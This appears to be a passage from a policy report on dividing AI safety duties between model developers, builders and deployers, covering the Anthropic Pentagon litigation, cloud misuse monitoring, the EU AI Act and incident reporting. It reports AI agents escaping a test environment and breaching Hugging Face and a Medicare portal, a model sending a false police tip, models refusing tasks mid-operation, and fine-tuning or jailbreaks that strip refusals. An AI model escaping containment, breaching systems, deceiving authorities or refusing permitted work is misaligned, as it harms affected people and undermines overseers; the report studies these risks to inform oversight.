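| Anthropic's influence | It can't access, change or shut down a model after delivery | It shapes every new version through training |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
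| Notice | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | A hearing afterwards was enough |
| Result | Anthropic won on nearly all its claims | Anthropic lost, 2–1 |

The courts disagreed less about what "supply chain risk" means than the results suggest. Bot Mutiny notes that the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law at issue there. The courts disagreed more sharply about why the government had acted.

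### The appeals court's reasoning

The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) began with Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. More than once, these restrictions had stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The dispute over the operation abroad then left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that the law covers "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

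Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company could still shape Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon could not keep using models "trapped in amber". A model that was never updated would soon be worse than its rivals, so the Pentagon would have to keep accepting new ones from a company it no longer trusted.

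Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar objection, though CCIA is a trade group that filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

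Whatever the law means, the majority identified a real hazard. If a model declines a task halfway through a military operation, people could die. A hazard analyst would classify this as an "omission", whether the cause was malice, a software fault or a developer's principles.

But excluding Anthropic does little to remove that hazard. According to the Northern District of California, the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Judge Neomi Rao used the same phrase at the appeal hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Another developer's model could also refuse a task unexpectedly, even if that developer had signed an "all lawful uses" clause, because a contract doesn't change what a model learned in training.

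The two restrictions, by contrast, were purely contractual. Both sides spent months negotiating them, but neither could use them to control the model. Training might have had some effect, since the principles Anthropic teaches Claude include respect for privacy, but the company had no technical means of enforcing the restrictions and could not have stopped a forbidden use by switching anything off.

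Testing addresses the hazard more directly. The Pentagon and its cloud providers already tested each new version of Claude before approving it, and the delivered model could not change on its own. The California court pointed out that the government never explained in the record why such tests would miss hidden biases or a decline in performance. The tests would probably catch common refusals, such as those at the CDC, but could easily miss one that happens only in a rare combination of circumstances, so a commander would still need a way to carry on without the model.

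On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought on 20 November that the court probably would, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing that month. Some contractors may give up Claude even for non-military work. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome suggest that contractors assess whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely.

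### Monitoring and confidentiality

Anthropic could not have checked whether the Pentagon was keeping to the two restrictions. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but the monitor can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the prompts or the scores. This keeps military secrets from Anthropic, but Anthropic then has to rely on the Pentagon to comply.

Goemans and colleagues consider whether the cloud companies that run models, or rent out the computers for them, could watch for misuse. This monitoring would also cover customers with secrets to protect, such as hospitals and law firms. The case for doing it anyway is that misuse may be visible only across many requests, each of which looks harmless. They mention a Chinese state-sponsored group that built an elaborate system around Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, in the autumn of 2025.

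| Method | What the cloud company looks at | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identification | Who the customer is | Critics consider it incompatible with other rules, such as those on privacy |
| Content monitoring | Signs of misuse in what customers ask and receive | It may not be legal or affordable at the necessary scale |
| Usage-pattern monitoring | Unusual amounts of computation | Heavy use may not be unusual enough to stand out |

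A cloud company could monitor content without having a person read all of it. An automatic classifier could look for a few kinds of misuse, such as work on pathogens, and keep records only when it is fairly sure it has found one. This is easiest when the cloud company runs the model for the customer. If the customer rents the hardware and runs its own model, or has highly confidential work, the company might need advances in confidential computing, which protects data even during processing. A program could then check the data without anyone at the company seeing it.

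Goemans and colleagues think the methods are most promising in combination. Suppose a content classifier flags 1,000 innocent customers. If 1 percent of innocent customers also show a sudden rise in computation, and the two signals are unrelated, only 10 of the 1,000 will show both. But the signals may well be related. If 300 of the 1,000 are security firms that regularly discuss attacks and use a lot of computation to search code for flaws, all 300 may show both signals, along with 7 of the other 700. Verifying the firms' identities would clear them and leave the 7, but it would also clear a criminal who worked at one of the firms.

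Monitoring may also break privacy promises in a customer's contract, and checking content takes extra computation. An attacker might spread the work across several cloud companies, none of which would see enough of it to be suspicious, so the companies would have to coordinate. Goemans and colleagues say nobody has yet studied in depth whether cloud monitoring is commercially, technically and legally feasible.

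A hospital's dosing tool would probably trigger such a monitor often, because doctors have good reasons to ask how much morphine is fatal. One compromise would be to send alerts first to the hospital's own security staff, who can lawfully check the patient's record and tell whether the question makes sense. They would pass on only the alerts they couldn't explain. This would work if the suspect were a rogue employee, but it would not have helped Anthropic, which was worried about what the Pentagon itself might do.

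### Does each level relax because of the other?

Upstream and downstream organizations assign safety work to each other. Google makes builders responsible for keeping the environment around a robot safe, and a developer's safety case may assume that companies that can fine-tune its model follow the terms of service. Anthropic did not run or supervise the Pentagon's tests of Claude.

None of this shows that anyone has become careless. The Pentagon's tests suggest the opposite, since it did not rely on the developer's results alone. The builders Gao and colleagues studied mostly blamed their lapses on a lack of guidance, not on misplaced faith in the developer. The Kenyan clinicians who let harmful advice through may have trusted the tool too much, been too busy to check, or not known the advice was harmful.

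The idea that each level relaxes because of the other is plausible but still conjecture. If true, it would matter a good deal. In the invented fault tree for overdoses, nurses missed 5 percent of the AI's 10,000 errors a year, leaving 500 for the pump to stop. If the developer halved the errors and the nurses, seeing fewer, began to miss 10 percent, 500 would still reach the pump. If they began to miss 15 percent, 750 would reach it, so improving the model would have made patients less safe.

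Researchers could test whether a reassuring system card makes builders less careful by giving two groups the same model and the same product to design, but showing the card to only one group. If that group ran fewer tests or listed fewer hazards, the result would be some direct evidence of the effect.

The gap may be widest for products that are much more capable than the model inside them. Goemans and colleagues want developers to keep assessing what their models can do with standard tools and more computation. They also want builders who add a lot of capability to take on some of the risk management. But a builder that doesn't realise how much it has added could leave this to the developer, which may not know the product exists.

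### What changes when anyone can download the model

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it gives up most of the control involved in these conflicts, because it can't restrict what people do with their copies or take them back. The table compares publishing the weights with keeping a closed model on the developer's servers and with an arrangement like Claude Gov, in which the customer receives a closed model that the developer can no longer access.

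| | Closed model, developer's servers | Closed model, out of the developer's reach | Openly released weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing what the model refuses | The developer can do it at any time | The developer has to train a new version | Anyone with a copy can do it |
| Withdrawing the model | The developer can | The developer can't, but can refuse to supply the next version | Nobody can |
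| Seeing the prompts | The developer can, unless it has agreed not to | The developer can't | The developer can't |
| Stopping an abusive user | The developer can close the account | The customer has to do it | Only someone who controls that user's copy or computers can |

With an open model, the CDC would have had fewer arguments about refusals, because its engineers could have fine-tuned the model to answer questions about disease, but an attacker could do the same. Goemans and colleagues warn that as extra computation narrows the gap between open and closed models, malicious users may turn to open models instead of trying to jailbreak closed ones.

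The Pentagon would gain more independence, because no supplier could withdraw the model and the department could try to train out any refusals it found. But it still couldn't be certain how the model would behave, since a downloaded model is as much of a black box as a delivered one and could contain unwanted behaviour that nobody had found. It would also have to train the next version itself or rely on somebody else to do so.

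The same added confidentiality that lets a hospital keep every patient's notes on its own computers lets someone designing a weapon keep those plans private. If that person rents hardware, the cloud company might notice, but content monitoring is hardest in that situation.

A deployer that takes control of an open model also takes on work that the developer might otherwise have done. When somebody publishes a new jailbreak for a closed model, the developer can block it on its own servers for every customer at once. A hospital running a downloaded open model has to hear about the jailbreak, find out whether its version is vulnerable and fix it, and its IT department may never have done this before.

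## Who is legally responsible for which risks?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 makes the developer of a general-purpose model responsible for the model, the company that sells a high-risk system built on it responsible for the system, and the organisation that uses the system responsible for using it as instructed. The Act goes furthest towards covering both upstream and downstream safety, but most of its rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. California's law and the main bills before the US Congress deal mostly with the developer. Britain has no law on frontier models and leaves AI products to each industry's regulator.

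### What model developers owe under EU law

The AI Act calls both model developers and system builders "providers". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text, which defines a provider as whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation for regulators, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They must also give system builders enough information to understand what the model can and can't do and to meet their own legal duties. Providers that openly release a model's weights can be exempt from the documentation duties, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

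The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, reduce any large-scale risks the evaluation finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The leading companies already promise similar measures in their safety frameworks, but a regulator can enforce the Act's duties.

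The Act's minimum list of information for builders includes the model's architecture, its number of parameters, the longest input it accepts, and the type and origin of its training data. It doesn't include error rates, which limits its usefulness. The builder of a voyage planner could learn how long a document the model can read, but not how often it misses a fact in one. The builder could argue that error rates are part of the model's "limitations", which the developer must explain, but the developer could reply that the list doesn't mention them.

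### What builders and deployers owe

A system can be high-risk in two ways. Its use may be on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. Or it may be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment before sale. A tool that suggests drug doses would very probably be high-risk because it would count as a medical device.

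The rules for these systems are close to ordinary safety engineering. The Act defines risk as safety engineers do, and a system's intended purpose includes "the specific context and conditions of use". The builder has to look for risks in that use and in misuse it could reasonably foresee. It must remove or reduce those risks through design as far as is technically feasible, and only then rely on other controls, warnings and training. It also has to make human oversight possible, monitor the product after sale, and correct or withdraw any product that doesn't comply with the rules.

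A hospital that buys the dosing tool is its deployer. It must follow the builder's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think the tool is dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the tool and tell the supplier and the authorities. It must also report any serious incident to the supplier immediately. These duties don't require anyone to pass the report on to the model's developer, so the developer may learn of a fault in the model only if the builder recognises it as one.

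The European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the definition of a safety component. Software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as performing a "safety function". But the definition still covers any component whose failure would endanger people, so a builder can't avoid the rules just by describing a risky tool as a time-saver.

### When responsibility changes hands

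Someone else becomes the provider of a high-risk system by doing any of three things:

- putting their own name on it, unless a contract allocates the duties differently
- making a substantial modification to it
- changing the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

If a hospital in Lyon buys a general-purpose chatbot and sets it up to suggest drug doses, it changes the chatbot's purpose and so takes on the duties of a manufacturer, including risk management, documentation and an assessment before use. Few hospitals would expect these duties to come with what looks like a software subscription.

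The chatbot's supplier stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must still supply technical documentation, explain "known limitations and failure modes" and, where relevant, give the hospital access for testing. This is the closest the law comes to requiring the deviation classes that McDermid and colleagues want developers to supply.

However, the supplier owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. That is fair to a supplier whose customer ignores the warning, but it also means any supplier can avoid the duty to help by adding one sentence to its terms of use. A hospital that goes ahead anyway is then fully responsible for a system it knows less about than the supplier does.

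A builder that starts from a bare model, rather than a finished chatbot, must agree in writing with the model's developer on what information, technical access and other help the builder needs to comply with the Act. The Act exempts people who publish free, open-source components from this requirement, unless the component is a general-purpose model. It is hard to see how a developer whose model anyone can download would sign an agreement with every builder who uses it.

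### The one-third guideline

A builder can also become the legal provider of a new general-purpose model by modifying an existing one. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, this happens if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The new provider's duties cover only its own changes. The one-third figure indicates how the Commission will apply the AI Act, which doesn't set a figure for modifications itself.

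Take a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, so that the threshold is 10²⁵. A builder fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens of medical text. If the model has 100 billion parameters, and training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, the fine-tuning takes

6 × 100 billion × 100 million = 6 × 10¹⁹ calculations.

That is 1/500,000 of the original training. The builder would have to do nearly 170,000 times as much to reach the threshold.

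Such a small change can still matter for safety. When Cao and colleagues fine-tuned downloadable models on harmless data, more than half of the resulting versions became clearly more willing to answer harmful requests. Small changes can also add a lot of capability. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which most techniques for improving a model after its main training raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. Retrieval, tools and system prompts involve no training, so a builder could add any number without approaching the threshold.

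The Commission had reason to set the figure high, since a low one would have given thousands of small companies duties designed for developers of frontier models. The high figure also matters less for a high-risk system such as a dosing tool, because its builder is responsible for the whole system, including the effects of fine-tuning that uses little compute.

The guideline leaves a bigger gap for modified models that aren't intended for a particular use. Somebody might download an open model, train away its refusals for a few hundred euros and publish the result. The modification would be far below the threshold, and the person isn't selling a high-risk system.

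### Model rules now, system rules later

The EU originally planned for nearly all these rules to apply by August 2027. The 2026 amendment postponed the downstream rules but did not change the upstream ones.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
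| High-risk systems on the list of sensitive uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The high-risk rules for a medical device built on a new model will therefore start three years after the duties for new models. Until then, the hospital's dosing tool still has to satisfy medical device law. But that law was not written with language models in mind, and the EU justified the AI Act's extra requirements by citing dangers such as unpredictable model behaviour.

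The delay also affects the information that builders receive. The postponed part of the Act contains the duties to explain failure modes, provide access for testing and sign a written agreement. Until December 2027 at the earliest, builders can rely only on the general information duty that already applies to model developers, and on whatever else they can negotiate.

The European Union's main reasons for the delay included late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements. Standards matter because the Act's requirements are broad. For example, a builder has to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and a standard can explain how to choose and measure that level. Regulators presume that a company following an officially recognised standard has met the legal requirement it covers.

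In July 2026 the EU was still describing these AI Act standards as delayed. It also wanted another set, which would build on them, for products that have to satisfy both the AI Act and their own industry's law. The Commission has until August 2027 to publish guidance for makers of regulated products. Its guidance on monitoring AI systems after sale isn't due until 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply.

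A company that puts even one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the deadline can generally keep selling the same system afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. (Systems for public authorities have a separate deadline.) This works well enough for a machine with a fixed design, but the builder of an AI product may replace the underlying model every few months, and it isn't obvious which replacements count as a significant change. A builder might even keep an older, less reliable model to avoid the new rules.

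The amendment moved machinery, including factory robots such as Atlas, into a group of products that stay almost entirely under their own industry's law. The Commission must add matching AI requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### The United States and Britain

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is an upstream law. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They have to publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A dosing tool that gave patients wrong doses one at a time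 in different hospitals would not normally meet that definition, even if it harmed far more than 50 patients in total.

Three proposals in the US Congress also concentrate on developers: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some unintended harm their models cause. None had become law by 4 December 2026.

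Britain regulates AI mainly downstream, through the regulators that already oversee medicine, transport, workplaces and other areas. It has no law for frontier models, and the government's AI Security Institute can test them only if developers agree. *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that the institute isn't a regulator. Developers don't have to let the institute see a model before release, tell it about incidents or act when its assessment differs from theirs.

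The committee found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, most of them upstream. For example, Britain has no power to demand access to models or stop a release, no compulsory incident reports, no independent checks on developers' safety claims, and no safeguards for models that nobody can recall. The committee's proposals include a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm. This might be difficult to enforce because most leading developers are in the United States and China. Britain could presumably control what they sell to British customers, but it would have less influence over an open model that British companies had already downloaded.

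An earlier parliamentary report, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), focuses on who pays when something goes wrong. It objects that large developers can pass liability on to deployers, which often have less money and are less able to spot the risks. The committee found that many regulators have some responsibility for AI but no single body coordinates them. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the committee's 20 recommendations would give both developers and deployers a duty to check for harm.

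The human rights committee wants whoever is best able to prevent a harm to be responsible for it. That principle is sensible, but it doesn't always make the developer responsible. Only the developer can find out why a model invents drug names, but only the hospital can make sure the model receives kidney results. If a patient died because the model invented a drug name and didn't receive the kidney results, a court would still have to divide the blame.

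### Should the law regulate those who modify models?

Williams and colleagues compare three ways governments could deal with the risks that builders create when they modify a model. A government could combine these approaches.

| Option | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate the builders | Register modified models, test them and report incidents | Too many builders for a regulator to supervise, and some lack the access they need to test properly |
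| Make model developers control the risk | Vet customers, watch what they fine-tune on, and leave a safety margin for later changes | Developers can't predict every change and have little control over open models |
| Pass no new rules | Publish voluntary guidance and clarify when courts should award damages | Guidance is easy to ignore, and courts act only after somebody has been hurt |

"Joining Upstream and Downstream Safety for Frontier AI" proposes starting with voluntary guidance and duties on model developers. There are few such developers, they have more money and expertise than most of those who build on their models, and several already monitor customers and restrict fine-tuning. There are far more builders. For example, Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 customer organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. Rules for all builders would be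 expensive to enforce and would hit small companies hardest.

This approach has its own dangers, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. A developer that is liable for what its customers do may ban most modifications, or store customers' conversations long enough to violate their privacy. A regulator with power only over the developer couldn't act directly against a reckless builder. A developer might also set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the law forbids the developer itself to do.

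"Joining Upstream and Downstream Safety for Frontier AI" therefore predicts that some builders will eventually need duties too. Its proposed rules would cover a builder only if it had modified a model that was already regulated. The builder must also have knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards, or had some other reason to believe that its changes could create an unacceptable risk. Such reasons could include a warning from the developer, a big jump in dangerous abilities or the use of a lot of computation. The builder would have to register and then show either that the risk was still acceptable or that it had added enough protection.

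This rule would cover someone who deliberately trains away a model's refusals, which the EU's one-third guideline doesn't. It works less well for accidents. A company that fine-tunes a model on coding examples may not know it has weakened the refusals, and under this rule it might be better off not finding out. Governments could fix that by requiring anyone who fine-tunes a regulated model for sale to rerun a short, standard safety test. Even a small company could probably afford the test if the model's developer supplied it.

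Goemans and colleagues make a stronger case for placing duties on builders whose systems can do much more than the underlying model. A company that makes a general model much better at finding software flaws knows what it has added and can test the result. Goemans and colleagues suggest that such builders could run evaluations and add safeguards much as frontier developers do, especially for systems that write code, do AI research or work on cybersecurity. The proposal excludes language-learning apps, customer service agents and most other products, which would remain subject only to existing laws.

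Training compute is a poor way to identify these builders, since good tools and instructions can make a system more capable without any training. A regulator could instead compare the system with its base model on the same dangerous tasks. But somebody would have to run the comparison first, and Goemans and colleagues admit that finding the relevant companies among so many would be hard. Several of them work for Google DeepMind, which would benefit if builders took on more responsibility.

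The two groups differ mainly over timing. Williams and colleagues would watch for harm from modified models before imposing duties on builders, and they found surprisingly few verified cases when they wrote in March 2025. That may be because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. Goemans and colleagues, writing in June 2026, would prepare the rules now, because waiting for model testing to fail would leave governments with nothing ready. Their argument is stronger for rare and very severe harms, such as a major cyber attack, because the first verified case could be a disaster. For ordinary product failures, governments have time to collect evidence first.

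### Dividing the work between regulators

Somebody has to check that the responsible companies carry out their duties. McDermid and colleagues propose that industry regulators continue to approve AI systems in their own fields, because they understand the hazards. National AI regulators would handle direct uses of general-purpose models, such as attempts to influence an election. They would also handle risks that cut across industries, such as a failure that hits the booking systems for trains, planes and ferries at the same time. The AI regulators would advise the industry regulators, who would report back any problem that might affect other industries.

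"Joining Upstream and Downstream Safety for Frontier AI" gives Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency as an example of an industry regulator. The agency would be responsible for AI that plans voyages on commercial ships. Suppose a British tanker nearly hits a new wreck because its voyage planner left out a navigational warning. The agency can work out what the ship should have done, whether the crew checked the route and why no other safeguard caught the error. It would have much more trouble telling whether the omission came from the builder's fine-tuning or from the original model.

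An AI regulator that had tested the original model on long documents might answer that question quickly. If the fault was in the model, the AI regulator could also warn the health regulator that discharge summaries might be leaving out medicines for the same reason. Neither regulator could do all this alone, so the proposal passes this part of the test.

The proposal works less well when the developer won't cooperate. The maritime agency could act against the planner on British ships, but the AI Security Institute has no power to make an American company hand over its test results. The proposal needs a national body with legal powers, and the lack of one is among the gaps the Commons committee found.

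Shipping also crosses borders. Many ships in British waters sail under the flags of other countries, such as Panama or Liberia, whose authorities are mainly responsible for certifying them. A warning sent only to the British agency would miss most of those ships. McDermid and colleagues assume that national AI regulators would work together as a network, which would also have to reach maritime authorities here.

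If the model's weights were stolen, the AI regulator might hear about it first, but it couldn't tell the maritime agency which ships were at risk unless somebody had recorded which model each planner used. The agency could ask for the model's name and version when it approves a planner, and require the builder to report any later change to the model.

The EU already divides supervision in a similar way. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. With some exceptions, it also supervises systems built on those models if the same company or corporate group made both the model and the system. National authorities supervise most other systems. Two nearly identical products could therefore have different supervisors if the model developer's group built only one of them.

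Marine equipment belongs to the same group of products as machinery, so the AI Act's high-risk requirements will apply to it only through the marine industry's own law. Under the 2024 Act, a national authority investigating a high-risk system can ask the AI Office for information about the underlying model if it can't get that information otherwise. That provision doesn't cover marine equipment, so investigators of a near miss at sea would have a weaker claim to the developer's data than investigators of a hospital overdose.

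A voyage planner that runs in a shipping company's office may not count as marine equipment. The Act's list of sensitive uses includes road traffic management but not shipping, so the builder might have no high-risk duties. The same planner installed on the ship's bridge could need approval, even though a bad route could run the ship aground in either case.

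## What would practitioners do differently?

Practitioners would plan for the model to change after approval and tell one another about errors caught in time. McDermid and colleagues point out that safety engineers have traditionally focused on the decision to deploy a system and looked less closely at later updates. That approach doesn't suit a product whose supplier may replace the model every few months.

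### When the developer replaces the model

Suppose a regulator has approved the hospital's dosing tool, and the developer of the tool's underlying model then announces a new version. The system builder can switch quickly, but most of its safety evidence came from the old version.

The announcement should specify when the old version will stop working and how long the two versions will overlap. It should also give both versions' results on the same tests and list any changes to the answer format, the filters and the instructions that the developer adds. The builder can't rely on an average improvement, because the new version may be worse at the one thing the product depends on.

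Builders don't always have long to adjust to a model change. Google retired the model behind the Spot inspection service 145 days after Boston Dynamics had moved its customers to that model. A dosing tool that needed new approval for every model might be awaiting approval much of the time.

The builder can save time by running both versions on the same past orders and reading only the cases where they disagree. If they disagree on 300 of 10,000 orders and a pharmacist needs two minutes for each, the review takes 10 hours instead of 333. This review won't reveal errors that both versions make, but the hospital accepted that risk when it accepted the old version. The builder also has to send some orders through the finished system, in case the hospital's software mishandles the new version's answers.

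The hospital would then try the new version on one ward, after deciding what would make it return to the old one. Suppose the ward places 1,400 orders a week, and the old version suggested ten times the right dose in about one order per thousand. Software could log every such suggestion, including those that nurses correct. The hospital would expect one or two a week if the new version were no worse, and it might restore the old version after a week with five or more, which would happen by chance in about one week in 70.

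If the new version made three times as many of these errors, the count would reach five in the first week only about 41 percent of the time. Ten hospitals of the same size could detect the increase much more reliably by pooling their counts. They would normally expect 14 errors a week and could set the limit at 25. If the error rate tripled, the pooled count would almost certainly exceed that limit in the first week. The builder is the obvious organisation to count the errors, since it already deals with all ten hospitals.

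The hospital can go back to the old version only while the developer still runs it, so the hospital still needs a way to work without the tool.

### What the regulator would need to see

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has a scheme for planned changes to medical devices that use AI. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer submits a plan describing the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effect they will have. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application for each, as the law firm Ballard Spahr explains.

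This suits a manufacturer that controls its own model. A builder that uses someone else's model can't describe the next version, because the developer may not have trained it yet. The builder could instead specify tests that any replacement must pass, but it would have chosen them for the old version's weaknesses, and the new version may have others. A reasonable compromise would be for the plan to cover the next version in the same series and require a new hazard analysis if the builder changes supplier or gives the model new tools.

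After each replacement, the regulator would need a short record with the names of both versions, the test results, any missed pass marks and the arrangements for restoring the earlier version. It could inspect a sample of these records instead of approving every change.

### How a near miss could reach other users

Some doctors write half a milligram as ".5 mg", without a zero in front. If the new version of the model sometimes reads this as 5 mg, and a nurse notices and corrects the dose, that is a near miss, which Wei and Heim (2025) define in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* as an event that could have caused harm but didn't.

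The nurse presses a button to report it. According to Carnegie Mellon University (2026), the behaviour of AI systems depends closely on their data, model components and context, so the report has to include the model's version, the order and the documents the model consulted. The software can attach all of this so the nurse doesn't have to type it.

The builder then invents 1,000 orders in the same style. If the new version misreads 40 of them and the old version misreads only 1, the fault almost certainly came with the new version. The builder can send the invented orders to the developer without sharing any patient's record. The developer confirms the fault in the bare model and warns its other customers, who might include a veterinary software company and the maker of a discharge assistant. Goemans and colleagues warn that if one or a few models become dominant, their subtle flaws will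 turn up everywhere. That concentration would also mean that one good report could protect many people.

The report could easily fail to reach the people who need it. The nurse may see no point in reporting an overdose that never happened. The builder may add a rule that corrects the fault in its own product and tell nobody. The developer may not know which of its customers handle doses.

### The reporting channels of late 2026

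Existing channels were mostly built for a different kind of event. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. Several similar incidents came to light at other organisations. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes one in which an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, and then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised, saying it should have shared its early findings before finishing its own investigation.

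The table compares the main places to report an AI incident. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is an industry body whose reporting channel appears in its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

| Channel | What it collects | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold |
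| New York and Illinois laws, from the start of 2027 | Essentially the same incidents, within 72 hours | The same narrow definition |
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful models | Serious incidents, without undue delay | No compulsory outside investigation or routine sharing of lessons |
| US federal guidance, voluntary | Agents that break through their operators' controls during training or testing, and near misses of that kind | Ordinary errors in products |
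| Frontier Model Forum | Weaknesses that attackers could exploit, threats to models, and dangerous capabilities | No part in compulsory reporting |
| Public incident databases | Incidents that anyone submits | Often too little detail to learn from |

Of these channels, only the public databases clearly cover the misread decimal point. The federal guidance covers near misses, but *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that these are events that nearly became "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions nobody asked for and compromises the limits its operator set. A dosing tool that misreads an order is performing the task the nurse requested, but incorrectly.

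Even when reporting is compulsory, it can be unclear what companies must report. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. According to Fischer and Presta, it is still unclear whether the law required OpenAI to report the breach, since it caused no death, injury or serious damage to property.

Nobody can report an event before noticing it. Hoefer describes a model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026 while Anthropic was testing it. Anthropic noticed the tip in late September and told the police in early October, so most of the delay came before any reporting deadline could have started.

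In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) want independent reporting to cover open models and the agents people build with them. They cite researchers at the University of Toronto who showed in June that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. A simpler problem arises when a hospital runs a downloaded model, because the model's developer may have no list of users to warn.

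Work on filling these gaps has begun. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a meeting that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held in May for more than 400 participants. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US administration's term for advanced AI.) The future work it identifies includes clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. In slides on incident response, NIST also proposes recommendations for misuse and malfunctions, including hallucinations and failures in high-stakes settings. The ISO/IEC 25870 standard covers what an AI incident report should contain, and NIST has compared existing schemes for it, including the FDA's systems for reporting problems with medical devices.

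### Learning from reports without punishing the reporter

A candid incident report helps other people avoid an accident, but it also helps a lawyer prove what a company knew and when. A pilot or nurse who expects a fine won't volunteer much information. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical American industries and found that few systems try both to learn from accidents and to hold people accountable for them. They suggest separate systems for the two purposes.

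GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends trial "safe harbor" arrangements that would encourage companies to report early and frankly. It also recommends requiring near-miss reports and independent investigations of the most serious cases. These recommendations are compatible only if the safe harbor covers the act of reporting and companies remain accountable for the harm.

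The Frontier Model Forum warns against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. But OpenAI left the Australian government uninformed for a month because it wanted to finish its analysis first. A better rule would ask for a short notice within days and a full report later. In the decimal point example, the builder could warn other hospitals as soon as it had reproduced the fault, long before anyone knew the cause.

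Reports should also come from different kinds of people. In a hospital, for example, pharmacists, porters and patients' families may see errors that a nurse doesn't. Wei and Heim cite a study of aircraft striking birds and other wildlife, which estimated that 91 percent of collisions reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of all reports and added details to another 7 percent. The regulator runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for people in different aviation jobs.

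### How four jobs would change

| Role | New task | Skill it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier evaluators | Test the outgoing and incoming versions for the same everyday faults, and publish both results | Designing tests that resemble ordinary work | Staff time just before a release |
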